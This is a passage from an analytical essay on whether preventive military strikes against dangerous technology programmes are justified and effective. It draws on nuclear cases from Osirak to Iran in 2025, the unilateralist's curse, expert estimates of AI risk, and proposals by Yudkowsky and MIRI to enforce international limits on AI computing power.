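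A 27 per cent chance is far above the 2.5 per cent threshold, though it isn't a "high probability". Even if a dangerous programme had only one chance in ten of causing a catastrophe, *p* would be 2.7 per cent, and the attack would narrowly pass the test. But a government that attacked after every alarm would attack six or seven countries, most of them harmless. If each attack carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, there would be roughly an even chance of at least one such war. So a government has to apply the test to its whole policy, because the combined risk of repeated attacks may be unacceptable even when the risk of each one looks acceptable.

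More evidence helps if it is independent. If a second agency with the same error rates independently checked a programme that had already set off an alarm, and also raised an alarm, the chance that the danger was real would rise to about 87 per cent. But if both agencies relied on the same informant, the second alarm would add almost nothing. Before the Iraq war, for example, one defector's story persuaded many analysts.

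The base rate, two in a hundred, is the hardest number to estimate. Doctors know roughly how common a disease is because they have seen many patients, but no programme has yet caused an existential catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count.

### Expert disagreement about AI

Intelligence agencies can only partly establish how dangerous a rival's AI program is. A government might know exactly where a rival trains its most powerful model but not whether that model's successors would kill everyone. It would have to ask experts, whose estimates of that risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

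In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. For the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10 per cent. A narrower disaster can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so these numbers are probably rough impressions that depend on the wording.

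In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Later, the institute had people who were worried about AI debate with sceptics for about two months. Neither group moved far. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. They all answered before the much more capable systems of 2025 and 2026 appeared, so they might answer differently now.

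In the invented example, a government that trusted the specialists would be just above the 2.5 per cent threshold, and one that trusted the superforecasters would be well below it. If they counted future generations and used the 0.2 per cent threshold, both could attack, but a government that trusted the sceptics still could not. A leader who had already decided on war could easily find an expert whose estimate supported it.

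Even the higher estimates don't justify attacking a particular country, because they cover AI from every source. If the total risk were 5 per cent and the holdout accounted for a fifth of it, stopping the holdout would reduce the risk by at most one percentage point, and by less if other developers took its place. Five per cent is also not a "high probability" in the ordinary sense, although few people would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing. Yudkowsky and Soares, who hold that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, would say that Bostrom's condition is met, but to act on that view a government would have to side with them against most of the researchers surveyed.

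In 2002 Bostrom gave his own estimate, though only for all existential risks combined. His subjective opinion was that it would be "misguided" to put the chance that one of them would destroy humanity below 25 per cent. In 2013 he reported that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the century were fairly typical among people who had studied the question, and that these also depended heavily on subjective judgement.

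### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every government judges the danger honestly and carefully, the chance of a mistaken attack grows with the number of governments able to attack, because only one has to get it wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When many actors can each take a step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it.

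If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to attack, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent. The chance rises with the number of independent actors, which is why lone psychopaths are so dangerous in Bostrom's 2002 story, and the same reasoning applies to the governments trying to stop them.

Allies' judgements are not fully independent, because they share intelligence and so tend to make the same mistakes. If all nine states relied on identical information and reasoned alike, the chance of a mistaken attack would be only 5 per cent, although they would all be mistaken together. The true figure probably lies between 5 per cent and the figure for fully independent judgements.

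Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. In the same way, if eight governments have looked at a laboratory and left it alone, the ninth should ask what it knows that they don't. Bostrom and colleagues show that the problem doesn't require selfishness or bias. In their model, each actor wants only what is best for everyone and makes random errors in both directions when judging a step's value. If the step's true harm is about the size of a typical error, four actors are enough for an even chance that at least one takes it.

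The paper gives the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might make an extraordinarily powerful bomb. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which, according to the paper, set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat was conscientious and his fear was reasonable, and the same might be true of a government planning a preventive attack.

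The unilateralist's curse also affects the holdout. If twenty countries could build a dangerous technology and nineteen decide against it, the one that goes ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. This supports Bostrom's view that such a country shouldn't be left to decide for everyone. But the country most eager to attack it is probably the one that most overestimates the danger, so the two governments most likely to fight are also the ones whose judgement should be trusted least.

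Bostrom and colleagues admit that history somewhat complicates their argument, since many people who defied their contemporaries turned out to be right. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. But it offers little support for a preemptive attack, because a mistaken leak seldom does as much harm as a mistaken war. A better argument for attacking is that the curse may do some good where people are otherwise too reluctant to act. Bostrom feared that democracies would be too reluctant, but the invasion of Iraq suggests that their reluctance does not always stop them from acting on bad evidence.

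### The remedies and the 2002 recommendation

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone acting for the common good should reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the curse. Governments could start by sharing their evidence and reasoning. This takes time, and they can still disagree afterwards, as the forecasters did. The evidence may also be dangerous to share. For example, a government might have to reveal how to make a replicator to prove that a laboratory was close to making one.

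A government could also discount its own judgement. An experienced bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth, because he will win only if everyone else values it less. A government should likewise assume that it is the most alarmed of those able to attack, and ask whether attacking still looks worthwhile. In one version of the paper's model, where the typical error is one unit, if there are two actors, each should act only when the benefit looks larger than 0.54 units. If there are four, each should act only when it looks larger than one unit.

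*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that whether a group of actors suffers from the unilateralist's curse depends on how they reason. The 2016 paper on the curse agrees that sufficiently rational actors could avoid it without talking to one another, but says that human beings probably cannot usually manage the calculation. A cabinet in a crisis seems especially unlikely to manage it.

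The simplest remedy is for each government to keep its own opinion but let the group decide, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". Governments could obey existing laws, hold a majority vote among the states able to act, or, if there was no time to vote, attack only if they believed a majority would support it. If nine states each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly supporting an attack, a majority would do so only about once in 30,000 cases. Shared mistakes would make wrong decisions much more common than that, but a vote would still stop a single alarmed government from attacking.

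Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem, because one member could block a step that all the others rightly support. Bostrom and colleagues treat the Security Council veto as this reverse form of the unilateralist's curse. If each of the five permanent members had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly vetoing a necessary attack, the chance of at least one wrongful veto would be about 23 per cent. The paper recommends obeying existing institutions only where this would lift the curse, so it doesn't clearly require a government to accept every veto.

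These remedies are compatible with part of the 2002 recommendation. A majority is much easier to get than the worldwide consensus that Bostrom despaired of, and a coalition that included most of the states able to attack could act over the objections of the rest. Bostrom also allowed a single "powerful nation" to act, but under these remedies it could do so only if it had good reason to think that most of the others would agree. If it had asked them and they had refused, the principle of conformity would require it not to attack, even if it was sure that humanity was in danger.

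It is unclear who should vote. A vote among the states able to attack would leave out most of the people whom a nuclear war would kill, and Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that there may be moral reasons to include everyone affected. They also imagine five nations that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Four agree to accept a majority vote, and Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding the fifth, which wants to vote but will spray whatever the result. By the same reasoning, a vote on whether to attack a holdout determined to build assemblers would exclude both the holdout and any government that would attack whatever the result.

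## Have attacks on dangerous technology programmes worked?

Attacks on weapons programmes usually delay them, sometimes by only a few months, and seldom end them. Almost all the evidence comes from nuclear programmes, since nobody has built a molecular assembler and no government has admitted to bombing a data centre to stop AI training. The delay is hard to measure because one has to guess how fast the programme would have gone without the attack. Scholars still disagree about this in the best-known case, Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

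### Osirak

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed a French-built nuclear research centre near Baghdad, known as Osirak or Osiraq. In less than two minutes they destroyed the larger of its two reactors, which was not yet operating. Iraq had signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which it promised not to build a bomb, and the reactor was officially for research. But according to the political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, in 1975 Saddam Hussein publicly called the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israeli agents had already damaged the reactor cores at a factory in France in April 1979, and they may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme.

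The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid twelve days later, in Resolution 487, as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to international inspectors. But it imposed no sanctions, and Israel kept inspectors out of its main nuclear site.

Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb when it fought an American-led coalition in 1991. The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak claimed in 2002 that the raid had set Iraq back by as many as 15 years. Reiter thinks it hardly delayed Iraq, partly because the reactor was bad at making plutonium, the material Iraq wanted for its bomb. The CIA estimated that the reactor could produce about 1 kilogram a year, the Iraqis 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even an advanced bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have taken between seven and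 a half months and five years to make enough for one.

Those estimates assume that nobody would have noticed Iraq producing plutonium. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously and reported every day, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have visited up to twice a month. To get enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move heavy, highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used far more fuel than research required, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped deliveries.

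After the raid on Osirak, Saddam rehabilitated the country's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, imprisoned since 1979, and told him to build a bomb in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their plants. On Jafar's advice, Iraq stayed in the NPT so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while work on the bomb continued elsewhere.

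Reiter's main opponent, Jeremy Tamsett, argues that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, and that Iraq never overcame the difficulties of enrichment. Reiter replies that Tamsett's figure for the reactor's output, 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, is three times even the Israeli estimate. By 1990 the Iraqis had one working centrifuge (a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium), and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Iraqi scientists had also not finished designing a usable weapon, so Reiter thinks Iraq would probably have had no bomb in 1991 even if Israel had not attacked.

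In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses newer Iraqi sources and takes a position between the two. She finds that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, as Tamsett says, but also triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter believes that Saddam had ordered a bomb as early as December 1979, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom Saddam's son-in-law called a "professional liar".

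One weakness in Reiter's case is that it assumes France and the inspectors would have stayed firm throughout the 1980s. Saddam might also have started a secret programme once he found that he couldn't cheat at Osirak. Reiter accepts this, but thinks it would have happened later. On either account, after Israel destroyed a reactor that foreigners were monitoring, Iraq replaced it with an unmonitored programme. The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this kind of result the "preventive war paradox", which Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes as a military action that succeeds as an operation but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

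Israel escaped the consequences because Saddam invaded Kuwait. In the war that followed, American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites, but many of the bombs missed, and some plants were not hit because the Americans didn't know where they were or that they existed. The programme ended mainly because inspectors searched the defeated country and destroyed what they found. Those inspections were close to the monitoring that Bostrom wanted force to achieve, but they required a large war.

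### Syria's reactor and Stuxnet

There is stronger evidence that Israel's next raid on a reactor worked. In September 2007 it bombed one that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to hide them from inspectors, and that few foreign leaders objected. Israel kept silent about the raid until 2018, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. There is no public evidence that he tried to build another reactor. Because the one at al-Kibar had been destroyed, the Islamic State could not take it over when it captured the surrounding region in 2014.

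Israel had asked President George W. Bush to bomb the plant first. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the mission would have been easy, but that attacking a sovereign country without warning or public justification would cause "severe blowback". The Israeli raid caused very little, though Bush may have been right about an American one. The raid certainly stopped a reactor, but it is unclear whether it kept Syria from building a bomb. American intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor, but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant for extracting plutonium.

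Stuxnet was malicious software that got into the control systems of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and made centrifuges break down while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Estimates of how long the attack delayed Iran's programme range from a few months to about two years, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout. As far as anyone knows, the software killed nobody. But it spread to computers in many other countries, and security researchers who found it there in 2010 published how it worked, so the Iranians learned what to guard against.

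### Iran since June 2025

Iran had prepared for an air attack much better than Iraq or Syria had. Its enrichment programme was spread over several sites, some deep underground, and Iran could build its own centrifuges. Israel began bombing on June 13, 2025, and American aircraft joined nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant except perhaps one, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

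President Donald Trump announced that the programme had been completely destroyed. In an early assessment that leaked within days, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would need a few months to recover, while the director of the CIA said it would need years. In July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. The war killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, according to Iran's count, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 in Israel.

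The attackers have not accounted for the uranium Iran had already enriched. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent on the day the bombing began, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Bombs usually use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time it reaches 60. If Iran enriched this stock further, it would have enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's standard, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس* (a Persian-language report, November 2025).

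The surviving plant is apparently the one Iran declared at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started first. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels that the attackers also hit. In November 2026, the agency told its members that it still didn't know exactly where the plant was, what condition it was in or whether it held nuclear material. Satellites have photographed vehicles moving near the tunnels, but *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors cannot tell from this whether there is uranium in the plant.

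A second war began on February 28, 2026, eight months after the first ended, and nuclear sites came under attack again. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that September but had no access to other facilities, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The same month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for breaking its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. On November 18 the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that he could not say where the material was or what had happened to it. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*, Iran now refuses to readmit inspectors to the sites until the war ends permanently and its other conditions are met. An Iranian deputy foreign minister suggested that the agency wanted to see the damaged sites to find out how well American weapons had worked.

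None of this proves that Iran is making a bomb, which it has always denied wanting. But the agency can no longer measure the uranium stockpile, as it did before June 2025, so outsiders cannot judge whether the attacks worked. They may have delayed the programme by several years if the uranium is under rubble and the Isfahan plant is in ruins. If Iran has moved the uranium to a plant that still works, the attacks drove out the inspectors and left the most dangerous part of the programme intact.

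The wider harm is also still growing. Fuhrmann had warned long before that Iran might respond to an attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. In November 2026 Iran was offering, among other things, to reopen the strait in return for an end to sanctions and the release of its frozen assets.

### Fuhrmann and Kreps's data

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They compared these statistically with the far more numerous cases in which no country considered attacking. Three things made a country more likely to attack or seriously consider it: the two countries had fought each other before, the country with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic, and the two governments'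 foreign policies diverged.

Past fighting had a strong effect, with an estimated coefficient of 2.845. That is nearly three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Fox and colleagues got the same number in 2020 when they reran the original code on the original data. This rules out a calculation error, but not a mistake in choosing which cases to count.

More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back, although Fuhrmann's own survey describes governments that seem to have been held back by these fears. The United States decided not to bomb nuclear sites in China in the 1960s or North Korea in 1994, partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe. India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, at the last minute on one occasion, and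 its officials worried about international condemnation. Part of the explanation may be that the data include attacks that were only considered, so a government that planned a raid and then abandoned it out of fear still appears as a potential attacker.

In a second study, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann examined whether attacks on nuclear programmes had worked, using all known cases from 1942 to 2007. They found some evidence that peacetime attacks had delayed the programmes modestly. The successful attacks either destroyed a critical facility or made it harder for the target to buy what it needed abroad. These results may overstate how well future attacks would work, because governments mostly bomb the programmes they think they can destroy. Israel attacked Iraq and Syria when each had one main facility, and left alone many programmes that would have been more difficult.

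Cases where governments chose not to attack provide a rough comparison. Restraint let the nuclear weapons programmes in China, Pakistan and North Korea succeed, but none of the three countries has used a nuclear weapon in war. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant, but the United States did not agree. South Africa later built six bombs, then voluntarily dismantled them. These cases offer little reassurance to anyone who mainly fears that an individual will use a replicator to kill people.

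### The Al-Shifa factory

All these attacks at least hit real nuclear facilities. On August 20, 1998, the United States fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory near Khartoum, Sudan. Thirteen days earlier, al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. President Bill Clinton's advisers believed that Al-Shifa was helping to make VX, a nerve agent, and had financial links to Osama bin Laden. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample, secretly collected near the factory, that contained a chemical used to make VX.

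The factory supplied a large share of Sudan's medicines, including treatments for malaria, although officials at first said they knew of no medicines made there. The United Nations had also approved a contract for it to sell veterinary drugs to Iraq. A chemist working for the factory's owner found no trace of the suspicious substance in samples from the ruins. The American government had frozen the owner's bank accounts, and when he sued, it released the money without defending its accusations in court. Clinton's advisers still stood by the decision, but the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

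The missiles killed a night watchman. The loss of the medicines probably killed many more people, but nobody has counted the deaths. Germany's ambassador at the time later guessed that there were several tens of thousands.

Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, and the United States opposed the request, though by then an investigation could have settled only part of the question. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, observes that preempting a threat may destroy the evidence that it was real. An attacker can make the same mistake with any plant that has both harmless and dangerous uses. The Americans had a chemical to test for, but no sample taken outside a data centre's fence would show whether a dangerous model was being trained inside.

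### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, the day after the second war with Iran began, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, judged this to be the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it handled work for the American armed forces. AWS wouldn't comment, and an Air Force contractor said that classified work stays in facilities inside the United States.

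AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power and cooling, so that if one zone fails the others can take over. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Several large banks, a ride-hailing service and two payment companies reported disruptions. The strikes damaged the buildings, cut the power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused further water damage.

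AWS first expected to need "at least a day" to restore power and connections fully, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that six months later AWS was unable to restore its Bahrain region, which had lost a second zone in April, or one of its three zones in the Emirates. Any data stored only in those places was permanently lost. AWS was still replacing equipment in the Emirates in September and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

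So a few drones did damage that one of the world's richest companies couldn't repair in half a year, but they did much less to stop the computing. AWS had advised its customers to move their work to other regions, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the second zone failed. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that the disruption was local, whereas software faults at AWS have caused outages around the world. The company has 39 regions, and *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) puts its planned infrastructure spending for 2026 at 220 billion dollars.

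A company training a frontier model would find it harder than a bank would to move its work to another data centre. A bank needs only a small part of a data centre, but a large training run needs a great many chips working together, and few sites have that many to spare. An attack on a training centre might therefore cause a longer delay than Iran caused in the Gulf. But a developer that had saved a copy of the model at another site could resume training from it, just as AWS customers with backups in other regions lost little.

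### What makes a programme vulnerable

Attacks have worked best against programmes that had few sites, relied on scarce supplies, belonged to a country without nuclear weapons and depended on knowledge that was not yet widespread. Iraq's programme in 1981 came close to meeting all four conditions. Assemblers, as Bostrom imagined them, and frontier AI each fail to meet some of these conditions.

| | Iraq, 1981 | Iran, June 2025 | Assemblers in Bostrom's story | Frontier AI, 2026 |
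|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | One main reactor | Several, some underground | Potentially any laboratory | Dozens of very large sites and many smaller ones |
| Scarce supplies | Reactor and fuel from France | Few; Iran made its own centrifuges | None once the first assembler works | Advanced chips |
| Nuclear weapons | No | No | Depends on the country | Yes, in both leading countries |
| Knowledge | Limited, with much foreign help | Widespread among Iranian scientists | Mostly public | Partly public, partly inside companies |

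The number of sites matters more for assemblers than for AI. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying any given site, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying every site is 35 per cent if a programme has ten, and about half a per cent if it has fifty. With replicators, destroying 49 sites out of 50 could still be a failure. With frontier AI, partial success is worth something, because a country that has lost most of its computing power can train only smaller models, or needs longer to train large ones.

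Outsiders can slow a programme by cutting off scarce supplies it depends on. During the Second World War the Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway because they thought Germany's nuclear research depended on it. A bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by a few months, and saboteurs later sank the ferry carrying the remaining stock to Germany. AI depends on advanced chips, which only a handful of factories can make, most of them in Taiwan. But a government that controls a scarce supply can often refuse to sell it. France declined to rebuild Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Iraq never got another. AI's dependence on chips therefore makes it easier to slow down without an attack, which weakens the claim that force is the last resort.

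An assembler programme would probably have this weakness only at the beginning. A government could restrict the specialised microscopes that today's experiments need, but once somebody had a general-purpose assembler, it could make most of the parts for the next one from ordinary chemicals. The best time to stop the programme would therefore be before anyone had shown that it could succeed, when the evidence of danger would also be weakest.

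Nuclear weapons don't make a country's facilities completely safe from attack. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear site in 1991, though they landed nowhere near it. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test, but decided against it. However, the United States and China, which lead in AI, could each destroy the other's cities, and neither is a plausible target for a raid like Israel's on Iraq and Syria. A coalition could more easily attack a small country that hosted a large data centre. But if an American or Chinese company owned the data centre, the coalition would still be attacking a great power's property, and the company could continue working at its other sites.

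Bombing is least effective against knowledge. After a two-minute raid destroyed its reactor, Iraq hired thousands more scientists. AI developers publish many of their methods, and some publish their models' weights, which anyone can copy. But the skill needed to run the largest training projects is concentrated in a few companies, so their rivals might take years to catch up. In Bostrom's story, where most of the research is already public, a raid on the leading laboratory would mainly help the one in second place.

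## How would limits on AI computing power be enforced against a state that refuses them?

No international limit on AI computing power exists, so plans for enforcing one are only proposals. The best known appeared in March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* magazine that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". His organisation has since published a draft treaty that provides for such attacks, including on countries that never sign it.

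### The *TIME* article

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Business Insider reported that 1,125 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He also thought people would have to succeed on the first attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

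He proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large clusters of chips, track every GPU sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. They would lower the cap over time, as better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. He would consider exempting AI trained only to solve problems in biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters.

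Yudkowsky meant the airstrike for a country outside the agreement that was building a cluster. He wanted the signatories to fear a war with such a country less than a breach of the moratorium. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to announce that they would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Like Bostrom in 2002, he thought a holdout could endanger everyone without meaning any harm.

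Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons if they continued the research. He replied on Twitter that he had not proposed nuclear strikes. He meant conventional strikes, even on a nuclear-armed country that threatened to retaliate, and he wanted the allies to accept the risk that it would launch its missiles. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. Nothing in his own article contradicts him. Vice's headline was fairer than its report, though, because Yudkowsky had ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear war.

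The clarification establishes who would launch first, but that makes little difference to how many people would die. Some critics asked readers to imagine the roles reversed, with China declaring that American AI threatened everyone's survival and giving the United States six months to close its laboratories before China bombed its data centres. The United States would almost certainly refuse, because it would suspect a bluff and expect further demands if it gave in. It would probably hide its data centres and speed up its research. At the deadline, China would have to back down or risk nuclear war, and the danger from AI would have grown in the meantime.

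Yudkowsky had a different situation in mind, in which the countries making the threat have already stopped their own training, so their demand would be less suspicious than one from a rival that was still racing. He imagined Britain, the United States and China confronting Russia. If the allies were going to bomb a Russian cluster whatever Russia threatened, he argued, Russia should know beforehand, since both world wars began partly because countries had not made clear what they would fight over. That is a good reason for the allies to be clear, but Russia could be just as clear that it would retaliate, and both sides would then find it harder to back down. Yudkowsky's only answer to that standoff is to accept the risk.

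Whether the risk of nuclear war is worth accepting depends mostly on how likely one thinks extinction is. Yudkowsky was nearly certain that everyone would die if development continued, so he considered almost any alternative better. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent has much more to lose from a nuclear war. They could also argue that a world frightened enough to consider airstrikes would have many other options, such as cutting off the holdout's chips, trade and internet connections.

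### Force, law and "violence"

Many readers accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He answered that all law ultimately rests on force, since people who break it go to jail and the police may shoot them if they try to escape. He therefore argued that a writer who proposes a law or treaty should admit what enforcing it may require. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force, and thought people usually reserve the word "violence" for the unlawful kind.

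Yudkowsky plainly wasn't encouraging anyone to attack a laboratory. But his distinction between lawful force and violence helps him little with a country that hasn't joined the agreement, because the agreement isn't law there. Governments usually enforce treaties with sanctions or by withdrawing benefits. Yudkowsky acknowledged that striking a non-signatory would be "extraordinary", and cited as a precedent Israel's raid on Osirak, which the UN Security Council condemned. Unless the Council authorised it, an airstrike on a non-signatory's data centre would very probably be unlawful too, so it would count as violence in what he himself describes as the ordinary sense of the word.

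Yudkowsky didn't expect governments to adopt his plan. He wrote that he had spent 20 years trying to create better options and now expected everyone to die.

### From an article to a draft treaty

Others began drafting treaty language for the idea within months. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained a draft moratorium, when few people had written anything so concrete. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had focused on technical research since it was founded in 2000. From mid-2023 it shifted towards policy and public communication, according to Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

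In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They proposed international monitoring of all chips that could train powerful AI, and suggested a ban on keeping more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. If a country insisted on building an unmonitored data centre and diplomacy failed, they wanted other countries to destroy the data centre, even at the risk of nuclear retaliation. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, says that members of Congress had asked for specific proposals. It presents the draft as a starting point by people who "are not policy experts" and may have made foolish mistakes.

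Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published the full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues rely on a weaker premise in the full text, arguing that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the agreement because no government tolerates a risk close to that from a nuclear power station.

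Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The council would act by consensus, so each country would have a veto. They estimate that if the United States alone stopped AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up, so they want the agreement to restrain countries that don't sign it. That estimate also suggests that the coalition would usually have time to try something other than bombing.

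### Thresholds, registers and inspections

The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. It bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and smaller ones are unrestricted. For models that existed before the agreement, it bans further training of more than 10²³ operations, since many of those models are already public and nobody can recall them.

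By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the limit. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as many operations as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low. They would have preferred to restrict what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

A developer who wanted approval would have to submit the code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

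The draft agreement also requires a register of chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility. Members would have 120 days to find and register all such groups, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and inspectors would confirm the destruction of broken ones. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models.

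The number 16 follows from the limits on training. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Someone with an unregistered set of 16 could therefore run a small experiment of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ and break the ban.

If one member suspects another of a violation, it can demand an explanation. The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Executive Council can then order a "challenge inspection", and the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. While the inspectors wait, other members may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. The Council can order up to 20 of these inspections a year in any one country.

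The United States and China must both approve every challenge inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues' proposal partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the information that the treaty's technical staff collects, so that each country's intelligence agencies can look for cheating by the other.

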